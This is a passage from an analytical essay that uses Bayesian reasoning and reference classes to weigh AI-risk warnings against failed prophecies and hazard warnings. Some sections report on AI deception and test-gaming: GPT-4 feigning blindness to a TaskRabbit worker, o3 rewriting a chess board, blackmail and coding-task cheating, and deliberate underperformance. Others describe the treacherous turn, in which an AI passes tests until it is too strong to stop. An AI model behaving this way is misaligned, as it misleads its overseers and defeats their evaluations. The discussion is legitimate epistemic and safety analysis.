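A worry from 1945 shows how well this can work. Before the first atomic test, somebody asked whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. Nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy, so the question was whether the reaction would sustain itself. As Cegłowski recounts on Idle Words, the physicists at Los Alamos calculated that there was a satisfactory margin of safety, and they could trust the result because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well. The worry resembled an apocalyptic prophecy, but anyone who could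 follow the calculation could judge the danger without considering that resemblance.

The rule for authority carries over to resemblance if a prophetic tone only suggests that the speaker believes the warning for bad reasons, such as a gloomy temperament. A reader who has the evidence doesn't need to know why the speaker believes it. But tone could also be a sign that the speaker has left out counterevidence, in which case it would still be relevant. Yudkowsky allows a similar exception for authority, since a good expert is more likely to know about any counterevidence. The exception matters more for resemblance because critics suspect alarmed speakers of leaving counterevidence out.

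Screening off also requires a reader who can tell a sound case from an unsound one. Suppose that 80% of true warnings and 20% of false alarms rest on a sound case. Suppose also that people with a sound case sound prophetic 60% of the time and people without one 90% of the time, whether or not the danger is real. Readers of differing skill, starting from even odds, should then respond to a case that seems sound to them as follows:

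| How often the reader judges a case correctly | Probability that the warning is true, once the case seems sound | The same, after noticing a prophetic tone |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (a guess) | 50% | 44% |
| 75% | 65% | 60% |
| 95% | 77% | 76% |
| 100% | 80% | 80% |

The tone matters almost as much to a fairly good judge of the arguments as to someone who is guessing. Hearing the arguments therefore doesn't make resemblance irrelevant unless you are very good at judging them.

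This is harder for AI risk than it was for the atomic test. Cegłowski calls the subject "string theory for computer programmers" because experiments could not test it in 2016. MIRI agreed that the difficulty of testing predictions was a huge problem, but argued that we must rely more on abstract argument when a full test could kill everyone. MIRI also made its argument easier to judge by listing five propositions whose failure would make it more sympathetic to Cegłowski. One is that an agent can become more powerful without becoming more benevolent. Another is that AI could improve itself in a feedback loop, with doubling times closer to weeks than to years. Someone who knows enough to assess these claims can mostly ignore how apocalyptic MIRI sounds.

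### Readers who cannot trust their own judgement

Scott Alexander describes the opposite situation in Slate Star Codex's *[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who proposed a radically different ancient history, and thought him obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed just as obviously correct, but the replies to them won him over again. He stopped going back and forth only after reading other cranks, who were nearly as convincing as Velikovsky but had incompatible theories. For example, Noah's flood could not be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and should stop trying to judge such arguments for himself.

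If arguments for true and false claims are equally likely to convince a reader, a convincing argument has a likelihood ratio of 1 for that reader. Alexander points out that the correct Bayesian response is then to keep one's prior. Because the reader learns nothing from the argument about whether the claim is true, the argument can't screen off the claim's apocalyptic resemblance, which keeps its full weight. A reader who gives AI catastrophe a 10% chance and hears a convincing argument for it should stay at 10%. If the argument comes with apocalyptic features that have a combined likelihood ratio of 2/3, the reader should go down to about 7%.

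Cegłowski applies Alexander's idea to AI. When he drove home at night through the forests of Vermont, listening to a radio show about conspiracies, he would sometimes pull over under a streetlight, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. Reading about superintelligence gives him the same feeling, which is a good reason for him to discount the arguments. But a listener who is as easy to persuade should also discount Cegłowski's talk, which is very funny and contains eleven arguments against the danger.

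Alexander rejected Velikovsky because he deferred to professors of archaeology, not because of how Velikovsky looked. A reader who defers to experts on AI won't necessarily become a sceptic. In 2017, MIRI could already list ten established figures, including Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, to show that concern about AI looked respectable.

Few people are, or should be, helpless about everything. Alexander still trusts his own reasoning on most matters, except for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He admits that the defence also protects false beliefs, since in some circles the claim that astrology doesn't work sounds weird. He thinks people without the defence are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, but that only they can discover that something everybody accepts is wrong.

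His experience with the cranks suggests a test. A reader can read the best cases on both sides of several old disputes whose answers are now known, and see how often the wrong side is convincing. Someone who would accept 80% of the true cases and 40% of the false ones is quite gullible, but should still let a convincing argument double the odds.

### Groups that produce their own evidence

Even an excellent judge of arguments can be misled if the people who fear a danger also produce most of the evidence for it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, argues that this problem affects research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that people don't want it to have. The paper compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. When the chimpanzee Washoe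 saw a swan for the first time, she signed "water bird", and her excited observers didn't ask how often such a combination would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs.

According to Summerfield and colleagues, most of the papers that report scheming come from a small, overlapping set of authors in a close community that thinks superhuman AI may be near. Their sincere concern makes them prone to read too much into what they see. Imminence and small numbers therefore matter here, regardless of tone, because they are signs that the community's beliefs may have filtered the evidence.

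Some of the examples are embarrassingly weak. OpenAI's GPT-4 became famous for trying to hire a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA and for pretending to be blind, but a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and done the browsing for the model. In another study, models gave wrong answers to questions about hazardous topics after researchers had instructed or trained them to do so, which mostly shows that models follow their instructions and training. The critics accept part of a study in which OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its games against a strong chess program, but they object that the study's definition of a hack also covered moves that were merely unexpected.

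As with the coffee story, selection weakens the evidence even if nobody lies. Suppose a dangerous model would behave alarmingly in half of all test scenarios and a harmless one in a tenth of them. One alarming result in a scenario chosen beforehand has a likelihood ratio of 5. Now suppose researchers try 20 independent scenarios and report only the most alarming result. They would almost certainly find an alarming result with a dangerous model, but they would also find one with a harmless model 88% of the time, so the likelihood ratio falls to 1.1.

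The solution is to find out how the evidence was filtered. If a study reports every trial and compares the model with a suitable control, its authors' fears hardly matter. Summerfield and colleagues ask for these practices because they think the risks deserve serious attention, and they note that some researchers had already begun using controls and registering their plans in advance. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) proposes also monitoring incidents outside the laboratory, because experiments may show only what a model can do when prompted, not what it tends to do.

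A filter can also favour reassurance. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to scheme. The reviewers found important gaps, which they attributed to the state of the field rather than to the company alone. They recommend outside review partly because developers have conflicting incentives and may look for evidence that confirms their hopes. A reader suspicious only of people who sound like prophets would miss that risk.

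### A resemblance of reasoning

The legal scholar John Danaher found a likeness to religion in how AI doomsayers argue, rather than in their tone. *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (Danaher 2015) begins with the problem of evil. The philosopher William Rowe imagined a deer that suffers in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. He argued that its suffering doesn't seem to serve any greater good, so it probably doesn't serve one, and that this counts against the existence of a perfectly good and all-powerful God. Sceptical theists reply that God may have reasons beyond our understanding, and that we know too little about the possible goods to conclude that the suffering probably serves none.

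Danaher sees similar reasoning in *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Critics had suggested testing an advanced AI in a sealed, simulated environment and releasing it only after it had repeatedly behaved well. Bostrom answered that a dangerous system might behave well until it was too strong for people to stop, and then take a "treacherous turn". It might also fail some tests on purpose to hide its abilities. In both cases, Danaher argues, believers reject the inference from how things seem to how they are by appealing to the plans of a mind far superior to ours.

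In Bayesian terms, the treacherous turn is a claim about the likelihood ratio of good behaviour. If a dangerous system would pass every test that a safe one would, the ratio is 1, and passing neither raises nor lowers the odds of danger. Someone who thought there was a 5% chance of danger before the tests should still think so afterwards.

Danaher thinks Bostrom's argument that an AI could hide its intelligence leads to one of two uncomfortable conclusions. The argument may be absurd, since it implies that IBM's Watson or Google's self-driving car could already be doing so. We sensibly act as if past sunrises prove that the sun will rise tomorrow, even though David Hume showed that they can't. Or Bostrom may be right, in which case we should be far more worried than he is and shut down all AI research.

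Danaher doesn't choose between them. He sympathizes with people who worry about AI, hopes to "debug" their reasoning, and says that legitimate concerns can easily survive his criticism. He doesn't treat the likeness as a refutation, since philosophers use similar strategies on many subjects. He also notes that God is supposed to have made everything, so all our experience is evidence about God's character, while a few tests reveal much less about an AI.

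The best reply to Danaher is that the treacherous turn doesn't depend on a mind beyond our understanding. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains it with King Lear, who offers his daughters shares of his kingdom according to how much they say they love him. The two elder daughters flatter him, receive everything, and then throw him out into a storm. Their speeches were poor evidence of love because a loving daughter and a greedy one both had reason to make them. We only have to understand that incentive, which is very different from saying that God's reasons are hidden from us.

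The reply also avoids Danaher's dilemma, because not every dangerous system could carry out such a deception. Suppose that safe systems pass every test, that half of dangerous ones recognise tests and always pass too, and that the other half fail each test half the time. Starting from even odds, one pass raises the probability that a system is safe to 57%, and ten passes raise it to 67%. More passes would leave it at 67%, because a dangerous system that has passed ten tests is almost certainly one that always passes. If only one dangerous system in a hundred could deceive its testers, a long run of passes would raise the probability to 99%. We don't need to worry that Watson is deceiving its testers, but test results should reassure us less as systems become better at recognising tests and planning. *The AI Risk Spectrum* says that current systems already have the building blocks of a treacherous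 turn.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) have since made a harsher version of the theology charge in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a response on behalf of the AI company Mechanize to critics who say its work will destroy the world. They consider Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* closer to theology than science because it offers no test that could prove it wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness is little evidence of friendly motives, since its makers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and his co-authors reply that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might also be planning to poison everyone, but that this is implausible without specific evidence.

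The cookies are a better example of a low prior than of strong evidence. A poisoner would bring cookies too, so the gift is weak evidence of which kind of colleague you have. You eat them because very few colleagues are poisoners. But the two sides dispute how many advanced AI systems would be dangerous.

Their complaint about testability is stronger, because Yudkowsky and Soares also cite bad behaviour, such as blackmail in an experiment and cheating on coding tasks, as support for their theory. If safe and dangerous systems were equally likely to behave well, neither good behaviour nor the blackmail would be evidence. But bad behaviour can be much stronger evidence than good behaviour. Suppose that on a given occasion a safe system has a 1% chance of misbehaving and a dangerous one 10%. Misbehaviour then multiplies the odds of danger by 10, while good behaviour lowers them by only 9%. Thirty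 independent instances of good behaviour would lower the odds by 94%, but thirty instances that a single deception could explain would lower them much less.

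## Choosing between failed prophecies and hazard warnings as the comparison

The argument over how far to discount AI warnings is mostly about which past warnings to compare them with. The starting probability that an AI warning is true is perhaps 0.5% if such warnings belong with prophecies that set a date for the end of the world, and 58% if they belong with the health warnings that Allan Mazur studied.

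### One case in many classes

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. We can classify an event in various ways, and its probability can change with the classification (Hájek, 2007). Philosophers usually treat this as a difficulty for frequentism, the view that a probability is a frequency within some group of cases, and many consider it fatal. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek argues that the rival views have their own versions of the problem, including the view that a probability is a person's degree of belief. Someone who calls an estimate a personal judgement therefore still has to decide which past cases should inform it.

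The choice of reference class can change an estimate several hundredfold. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, asked how often the arrival of a much more intelligent species drives other species extinct. About half of all megafauna species (very large animals such as mammoths) died out soon after humans arrived. Those extinctions give a rate of 50% if humans are the only species in the class. If the class is the eight living species of great ape, the same extinctions give an average of 6.25%, because the other seven species have apparently never wiped out anything. For all 450 or so species of primate, the average is 0.11%.

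The philosopher Hans Reichenbach thought that no formal rule could settle what to do when a case belongs to two classes with different rates and nobody knows the rate where they overlap. The only remedy, he thought, was to collect more cases from the overlap. For AI, the overlap consists of warnings that sound like prophecies and also rest on scientific reasoning, such as Szilard's about atomic weapons and Ehrlich's about famine.

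### Reference class tennis

The argument can go badly when each side picks its own reference class, as happened on LessWrong. A user called taw proposed judging predictions by the outcomes of similar ones, and applied this to the singularity, the idea that AI will improve itself and rapidly transform the world. It belonged, taw wrote, among "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil", a huge class without a single success. taw invited readers to find a class in which the singularity was likely. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied by putting taw's scepticism among "beliefs the future will be just like the past", and said that class also had a success rate of zero. He called the exchange "Reference Class Tennis" and told taw to make the next move.

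Both zeros depend on how the cases are scored. taw's class has no successes only if agriculture and the Industrial Revolution don't count as new worlds, and several readers thought they should. Yudkowsky's class has none only if any change at all refutes the belief. As another reader objected, someone who doubts the singularity isn't predicting that everything will stay the same.

In a longer reply, Yudkowsky explained when he thinks this kind of comparison works. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish an essay ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which is also when they said they had finished similar work in the past. A forecaster who ignored their plans and asked when they had finished similar work would have been right. Yudkowsky compares such a forecast to drawing one more ball from the same barrel, because the old cases resemble the new one as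 closely as they resemble each other.

Yudkowsky thinks nothing like this is true of self-improving AI. If he had to choose a reference class, he would group it with the origin of life and the arrival of human design. The economist Robin Hanson extrapolates from earlier jumps in economic growth, such as the invention of agriculture, and projects an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky would rather reason about causes and accept vague predictions. That is sensible for someone who can judge the causal arguments, but it is little help to a reader who finds both sides convincing and has only the track record to go on.

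One commenter asked for data instead of another reference class. The commenter, who gave cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) about a 5% chance of working, pointed out that a track record counts against that estimate only if substantially fewer than 5% of similar forecasts came true. Likewise, a class in which 4% of warnings were true is a strong objection to near-certainty about AI catastrophe, but not to an estimate of 5%.

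A similar exchange took place on the Effective Altruism Forum after Briggs compared the expected arrival of AI to the coming of a god. One commenter replied with three imagined warnings. In 1942, a physicist says that atomic weapons will arrive in ten years or a hundred, and that humanity might go extinct if it doesn't prepare. In January 2020, a doctor wants to lock down a province because of a new disease with an unknown death rate. In 1519, a scout tells the Aztecs that strangers have landed in giant boats, and a few priests wonder whether a god has returned. The listener scoffs because the same priests have warned for years that the sun might not come up. The Spanish soon destroy the empire.

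The last example is the cleverest because the danger is real even though the priests are wrong about the god. But the commenter chose all three examples because disaster followed, and the scout's report is fiction. A base rate for doctors who want to lock down a province would have to include every doctor whose outbreak died out.

Briggs responded by defining the class more precisely, as claims that a godlike creature is coming, possibly soon, and that people will have heaven on earth if they do the right things first and will perish if they don't. Almost all such claims are religious, so the class could hardly contain a success. The commenter objected that the class may also be smaller than it looks, since Christianity is the obvious example and most religions have no messiah. Briggs later wrote that messianic claims about AI were still very likely wrong, but that people from cultures steeped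 in Christianity or Judaism may use such language to express any large hope or fear, and that this is no reason for complacency about AI.

### The record of dated prophecies

There is a serious case for using failed prophecies as the comparison. Warnings of extinction by AI, unlike warnings about saccharin, are predictions that human history is about to end or change beyond recognition. People have made such predictions for two thousand years, often sincerely and ingeniously, and the world has not ended. Someone who suspects that the AI warnings come from the same weakness for such stories has good reason to start from that record.

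The web page *Library of Date Setters of The End of the World* lists more than 200 failed predictions. Its compiler is a Christian who believes that the end is coming but that nobody can know when. Laplace's rule of succession is the usual way to turn an unbroken run of failures into a small positive base rate.

Let *p* be the unknown share of such predictions that are true, and suppose that before looking at the record we consider every value of *p* between 0 and 1 equally likely. The probability of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Using this to weight each possible value of *p* and taking the average gives:

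∫ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* / ∫ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = [1 / ((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2))] / [1 / (*n* + 1)] = 1 / (*n* + 2)

With *s* successes among *n* cases, the same reasoning gives an estimate of (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2), as if we had added one success and one failure to the record. For 0 successes in 200 predictions, the estimate is 1/202, or about 0.5%, and on the same assumptions we can be 95% sure that the true share is below 1.5%.

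This treats the 200 failures as independent, but they are not. Harold Camping, an American radio preacher, supplied six of the best-known dates, three of them in the autumn of 1994. Herbert W. Armstrong, who founded the Worldwide Church of God, supplied four. Many people who never met also assumed that the world would last 6,000 years and disagreed only about when it began, which led them to dates such as 1862, 1975 and 1997. If scripture doesn't contain a hidden date, all of these predictions fail together, so later failures add almost no evidence after the first few.

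Survey statisticians have a rough formula for this. If *n* cases fall into groups of *m*, and *c* is the correlation between outcomes in the same group, the cases are worth about *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*c*) independent ones. Suppose that the 200 predictions come from ten traditions of interpretation with 20 predictions each:

| Correlation within a tradition | Equivalent number of independent failures | Estimated share that are true |
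|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 69 | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 4.8% |
| 1 | 10 | 8.3% |

The 8% in the last row partly reflects the 50% average that Laplace's rule starts from, since ten failures are too few to remove its influence. It doesn't mean that one prophecy in twelve is true. Anyone with independent reasons to doubt that the Book of Daniel encodes a date should give the next date derived from it a far lower chance of being right.

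For AI, though, the number of traditions matters more than the number of dates. Nobody derives the danger of AI from Daniel, so an AI warning, if it is a prophecy at all, belongs to a new tradition rather than adding a date to an old one. The relevant question is therefore how often new traditions turn out to be right, and ten failed traditions count against the warning much less than 200 failed dates would.

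Lists of failed doomsdays also mix different kinds of prediction. Some include the Y2K fault or a calculation in the journal *Science* that the human population would become infinite around 13 November 2026 if its historical growth continued. That calculation was a mathematical extrapolation, and it tracked the real population until the 1990s. Removing such items still leaves no successful religious prophecies, but a correct one could have left nobody to record it, so the count needs a separate correction for this bias.

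### Hazard warnings and technological dooms

AI warnings also have much in common with the hazard warnings Mazur studied. Many of the people who give them are scientists working on the technology. They describe a mechanism and publish experiments that other researchers can criticize, as Summerfield and colleagues did with the studies of scheming. William Miller's critics could dispute his reading of the Bible, but they could not test it by experiment.

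Mazur's 58% is still a generous figure for warnings of catastrophe, because a hazard could count as real and be far too small to end civilisation.

Ben Landau-Taylor's essay in Palladium nearly supplies the overlap that Reichenbach wanted. It lists seven popular predictions, excluding those about AI, that technology would end civilisation, most of them backed by scientists or statesmen. In 1932, the former British prime minister Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation and that air power would do most of the damage. Bombers did destroy cities, but European civilisation survived. Landau-Taylor estimates that the Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's population, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War, and that new weapons such as tanks and aircraft probably caused less than a tenth of the deaths.

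After seven failures and no successes, Laplace's rule gives a 1/9, or 11%, chance of success in the next case. But not all seven are clear failures. The fears of worldwide fallout and of nuclear winter (smoke from burning cities that blocks sunlight and ruins harvests) concerned a nuclear war that hasn't happened. Landau-Taylor considers nuclear winter discredited, because smoke from the oil fires of the 1991 Gulf War didn't rise as predicted and smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 left the stratosphere sooner than the models implied. Those are fair tests of parts of the theory, but neither reproduced the burning of a hundred cities. Global warming is still under way, and the danger from pollution was at least partly averted.

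That leaves air war, overpopulation and exhausted resources. With three failures, the rule gives 20%, and that figure again comes mostly from the rule's starting assumption. If one such warning in ten were true, there would be a 48% chance of seven failures in a row, so even all seven failing would be unremarkable.

Landau-Taylor's class also includes only predictions that became popular. It therefore leaves out the nineteenth-century "coal question". Intellectuals worried then that industry would run out of fuel, but the public hardly noticed. It leaves out Szilard's true warning of 1939 too, which he and Einstein delivered privately to one reader.

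The candidate classes so far give very different starting points:

| Past warnings | Record | Estimate by Laplace's rule | Main weakness as a guide to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious predictions, counted by date | 0 of 200 | 0.5% | Failures are not independent |
| Religious predictions, counted by tradition | 0 of 10 | 8% | The number of traditions is a guess |
| Environmental alarms collected by Green and Armstrong | 0 of 26 | 4% | Disputed scores, and a search that favoured scares |
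| Technological dooms in Palladium | 0 of 7 | 11% | Few cases, several of them unsettled |
| Mazur's health warnings | 18 of 31 | 58% | Most of the hazards were small |

### Classes of events instead of warnings

Another approach ignores warnings and asks how often events like the arrival of superhuman AI have ended in disaster. Freitas-Groff did this in 2023 and knew of no earlier attempt. The survey covers several kinds of precedent and converts each into a chance that AI causes human extinction within fifty years:

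| Class | Weighted average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of more intelligent or invasive species | 6.7% | 0 to 67% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% | 0.6% to 6.3% |
| Serious defects in cars, drugs and other products | 2.3% | almost 0 to 58.5% |
| AI systems up to 2023 | 0.07% | 0 to 0.1% |
| Other alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0.005% | 0 to 0.06% |

The figure for inventions comes from a variant of Laplace's rule that adds half a success and half a failure to the record, instead of one of each. With no extinctions after *n* inventions, the estimate is 1 / (2*n* + 2). Freitas-Groff's range corresponds to counting between about 7 and 80 threatening inventions, so the result depends almost entirely on how broadly one defines "threatening".

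Freitas-Groff concluded that reasonable ways of combining the classes put the chance of extinction from AI by 2070 anywhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. Much of that spread comes from the choice of averaging method, which can change the estimate by a factor of more than 100 even when the classes and weights stay the same. A weighted arithmetic mean gives about 4%, while a weighted geometric mean, which is more sensitive to very small numbers, gives about 0.03%.

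The survey also estimated the share of the resources now available to humans that an AI would come to control. These estimates were much higher than the extinction figures, ranging from 5% to 60%. Losing control of the future without dying out would also be a catastrophe, so the extinction figures alone understate the risk that the reference classes imply.

Freitas-Groff answers the charge of reference class tennis well, arguing that some classes are more plausible than others, that the spread of results is informative, and that the exercise shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a very high or very low probability. People who take the fate of other animals under humans as their guide have the most reason to worry. Most of the classes don't support a probability of doom above one half.

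The survey is now out of date, and Freitas-Groff called it rough even at the time. Its most outdated part is the class of existing AI systems, which covers only systems from 2023 and earlier. That class relied on a database with at most a few dozen deadly incidents, and none of the statistical distributions that Freitas-Groff tried fitted the data.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the whole approach, arguing that extinction by AI has no reference class. In their view, animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and fatal accidents are no guide to whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They also doubt that expert judgement can make up for the lack of one. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%,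 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record on shorter-range questions) put it at 0.38%. The participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to using such numbers in policy, especially to justify burdensome restrictions. But if we can't use the extinction of mammoths to estimate the risk from AI, we can't use William Miller's failed prophecy either. A critic who accepts their argument has to give up the claim that two thousand years of failed prophecy make AI catastrophe improbable.

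Their argument is weaker when applied to classes of warnings. Extinction by AI has never happened, but people have warned of disasters thousands of times, and we can find out how often they were right. Whether that record applies to AI depends on how closely AI warnings resemble the earlier ones in the respects that made those true or false.

### What makes a class worth using

A reference class is a good guide if the same process produced its members and the new case, if someone defined the class before looking at the outcomes, and if it has enough members to give a stable rate.

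Comparing cases works because they share a process. One LessWrong reader explained that grouping things by visible traits helps only when it also groups them by the hidden traits that determine what happens to them. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise think that accuracy depends on how similar the processes are, and they rank examples from easy to hard. Past tosses of a coin are an excellent guide to the next one. For car accidents, an insurer's estimate might change by 20% depending on which past drivers it uses. Political events are harder. When Greece seemed likely to leave the euro, the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock noted that one could compare this to failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the risk of extinction from AI much harder still to estimate.

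To assess the process that led someone to give a warning, it helps to ask whether different facts would have changed the warning. Miller would have announced the same date whatever chemists or astronomers discovered, whereas Molina and Rowland could not have kept warning about the ozone layer if aircraft had found no reactive chlorine in it. Some AI warnings cite experiments that could have come out differently, while others repeat arguments made before there was anything to test. A reference class made up only of cases like Miller's, or only of cases like Molina and Rowland's, will therefore fit AI warnings badly.

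The boundary matters because people who know the outcomes can draw it to suit themselves, as taw and Yudkowsky both did. *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem* describes lawyers facing the same problem with statistics about poisoning claims, property values and drug smuggling. It proposes using model selection, a branch of statistics that compares models by how well they fit the data and penalises complexity that doesn't improve the fit enough to justify it.

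Under the Akaike information criterion, a common method for comparing models, an extra division of the cases is justified only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 1. The log-likelihood is the natural logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the actual record. Treated as a single class, the 200 failed prophecies and Mazur's 31 warnings have 18 successes in 231, a rate of 8%, and a log-likelihood of −63.2. Dividing them into prophecies and health warnings gives success rates of 0 and 58% and raises the log-likelihood to −21.1. This improvement of 42 is far above the threshold of 1, so the division is clearly justified.

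If, as in the earlier invented example, 9 of Mazur's 18 valid warnings and 6 of his 13 mistaken ones had extra promotion, dividing the warnings again by promotion would bring an improvement of only 0.02. A critic who wants a separate class for heavily promoted warnings would need much better evidence that promotion makes a difference.

Different people compiled the two lists for different purposes, so part of the gap between them may reflect what each compiler was looking for. And although the method can show that it matters whether a warning is classed as a prophecy or a health warning, it can't show which class AI belongs in.

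The need for enough cases conflicts with the need for similar ones, since every condition that makes a class more like AI also makes it smaller. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that the problem is easier for people who make many predictions at once, and that statistical tools can keep it small across the whole set, although they can't solve it for an individual case. A hospital with 10,000 patients can check its predictions separately for old patients, for diabetics and for old diabetics, and correct whichever are wrong, but with AI there is only one case to predict.

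### Mixing two processes

None of the classes above does well on all of these points, but nobody has to choose just one. A person who is unsure what kind of process lies behind a warning can give each possibility a weight. If the weights are *w*₁ and *w*₂, and the base rates are *r*₁ and *r*₂, the probability that the warning is true is the weighted average:

P(T) = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂

Suppose a warning comes either from a prophecy-like process, whose warnings are true 0.5% of the time, or from an evidence-led one, whose warnings are true 58% of the time. If the two processes are equally likely, the probability that the warning is true is 0.5 × 0.5% + 0.5 × 58%, or about 29%.

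The apocalyptic features now count as evidence about which process produced the warning. Suppose that 90% of prophecy-like warnings have all the features, and 60% of evidence-led ones do. For a warning that has them all, the weights become proportional to 0.5 × 0.9 and 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.45 and 0.30. These rescale to 60% and 40%. The probability that the warning is true is then 0.6 × 0.5% + 0.4 × 58%, or 23.5%.

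The same answer comes from counting 4,000 imaginary warnings:

| | Prophecy-like | Evidence-led | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All warnings | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| True warnings | 10 | 1,160 | 1,170 |
| Warnings with the features | 1,800 | 1,200 | 3,000 |
| True warnings with the features | 9 | 696 | 705 |

Of the 3,000 warnings with the features, 705 are true, so the resemblance lowers the probability that a warning is true from 29% to 23.5%. The likelihood ratio is 0.74, because 60% of the true warnings in the table have the features and 81% of the false alarms do.

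Multiplying the odds by another 2/3 because the warning is urgent and concerns an imminent catastrophe would count the resemblance twice. It would give a probability of 17%, although 23.5% of the warnings with exactly these features are true.

The same mistake is harder to spot in the starting weights. Someone may give the prophecy-like process a weight of 50%, rather than 20%, because AI warnings sound like prophecies. The step from 29% to 23.5% then counts that resemblance a second time. The starting weights should come from other information, such as how many public warnings of any kind turn out to rest on evidence.

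A further likelihood ratio is legitimate only if the features distinguish true from false warnings produced by the same process, and the ratio should be the one for that process. Suppose the features appear in 50% of true evidence-led warnings and 74% of false ones, so that they still appear in about 60% of evidence-led warnings overall. The probability would then be about 20% instead of 23.5%. Mazur's finding that heavily promoted health warnings were about as likely to be valid as others suggests that the actual difference is smaller.

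The final probability depends much more on the base rate for hazard warnings than on the one for prophecies. Replacing the 0.5% rate for prophecies with the 8% that comes from counting traditions raises the final probability from 23.5% to 28%. Replacing the 58% rate for hazard warnings with the 11% from Landau-Taylor's technological dooms lowers it to less than 5%. The number of independent prophecies that have failed, which critics like to count, therefore hardly affects the result. The more important question is how often evidence-led warnings are true when the predicted harm is the end of civilisation, and we have only a handful of doubtful cases from which to estimate that.

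The starting weights matter as much:

| Starting weight on the prophecy-like process | Probability before seeing the features | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52% | 50% |
| 50% | 29% | 23.5% |
| 90% | 6.3% | 4.5% |
| 99% | 1.1% | 0.9% |

In every row the features make less difference than moving to the next row would, so a reader can improve the estimate more by looking for direct evidence of how the warning came about. For example, if outsiders have independently checked the observations behind 60% of evidence-led warnings but only 2% of prophecy-like ones, then starting from equal weights, learning that this warning's observations were checked is alone enough to raise the weight on the evidence-led process to 97% and the probability that the warning is true to 56%. Learning afterwards that the warning has all the apocalyptic features lowers that probability only to 55%.

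## Correcting the record of doom for our own survival

Our survival is evidence about how dangerous the world is, and once we count it, the ordinary reading of failed extinction predictions needs little or no correction. People who defend catastrophe warnings sometimes conclude that the record of failures proves nothing, because survivors would find that every such prediction had failed however dangerous the world was. They are right about what survivors would find, since nobody would be left to record an extinction, but their conclusion doesn't follow because it ignores the evidence from survival.

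Soon after Briggs compared AI warnings to prophecies of a coming god, the blog Cold Button Issues objected in *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* that we must live in a world that didn't end, so we will always underestimate the chance that it will. The post adds, "For all we know, doomsday preachers may be great at their job." This argument appeals to an observation selection effect, a distortion that arises because some outcomes would have left nobody to observe them. The anthropic shadow is the set of past catastrophes that we could not find in our own history because they would have prevented our existence.

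### Why survivors find fewer catastrophes

The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument a scientific form in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), after some people feared that a particle collider at Brookhaven might destroy the Earth. One imagined danger was vacuum decay, in which empty space collapses into a lower-energy state and the collapse spreads at the speed of light. Tegmark and Bostrom wrote that life's survival on Earth for nearly four billion years gives "a false sense of security" about how rare such events are. Even if vacuum decay typically sterilised a region like ours every 10,000 years, any observers would still find themselves in a region that it had missed.

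They found evidence free of this bias in the date of Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay were common, few regions would last long, and most observers would live on planets that had formed early. It would then be surprising to find ourselves on a planet that formed as late as ours. They calculated that the chance of this is below 5% if regions last less than 2.5 billion years on average, and below 0.1% if they last less than 1.1 billion. They concluded that sterilising events happen at most about once per billion years.

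This reasoning works for vacuum decay, which would destroy a region whether or not it contained a planet yet. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* objects that it doesn't work for most of the other dangers Tegmark and Bostrom discuss. Hostile robots that colonise space, for example, would probably go to existing planets rather than wait aeons in places where one might form. The extended version of their paper relies on other evidence for several of these dangers, such as the fact that no planet from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole.

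In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) extended the worry to asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars, and argued that the frequencies of catastrophes that destroy observers are "systematically underestimated". Their best-known figure, a factor of 5.5, had already appeared in Ćirković's *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007).

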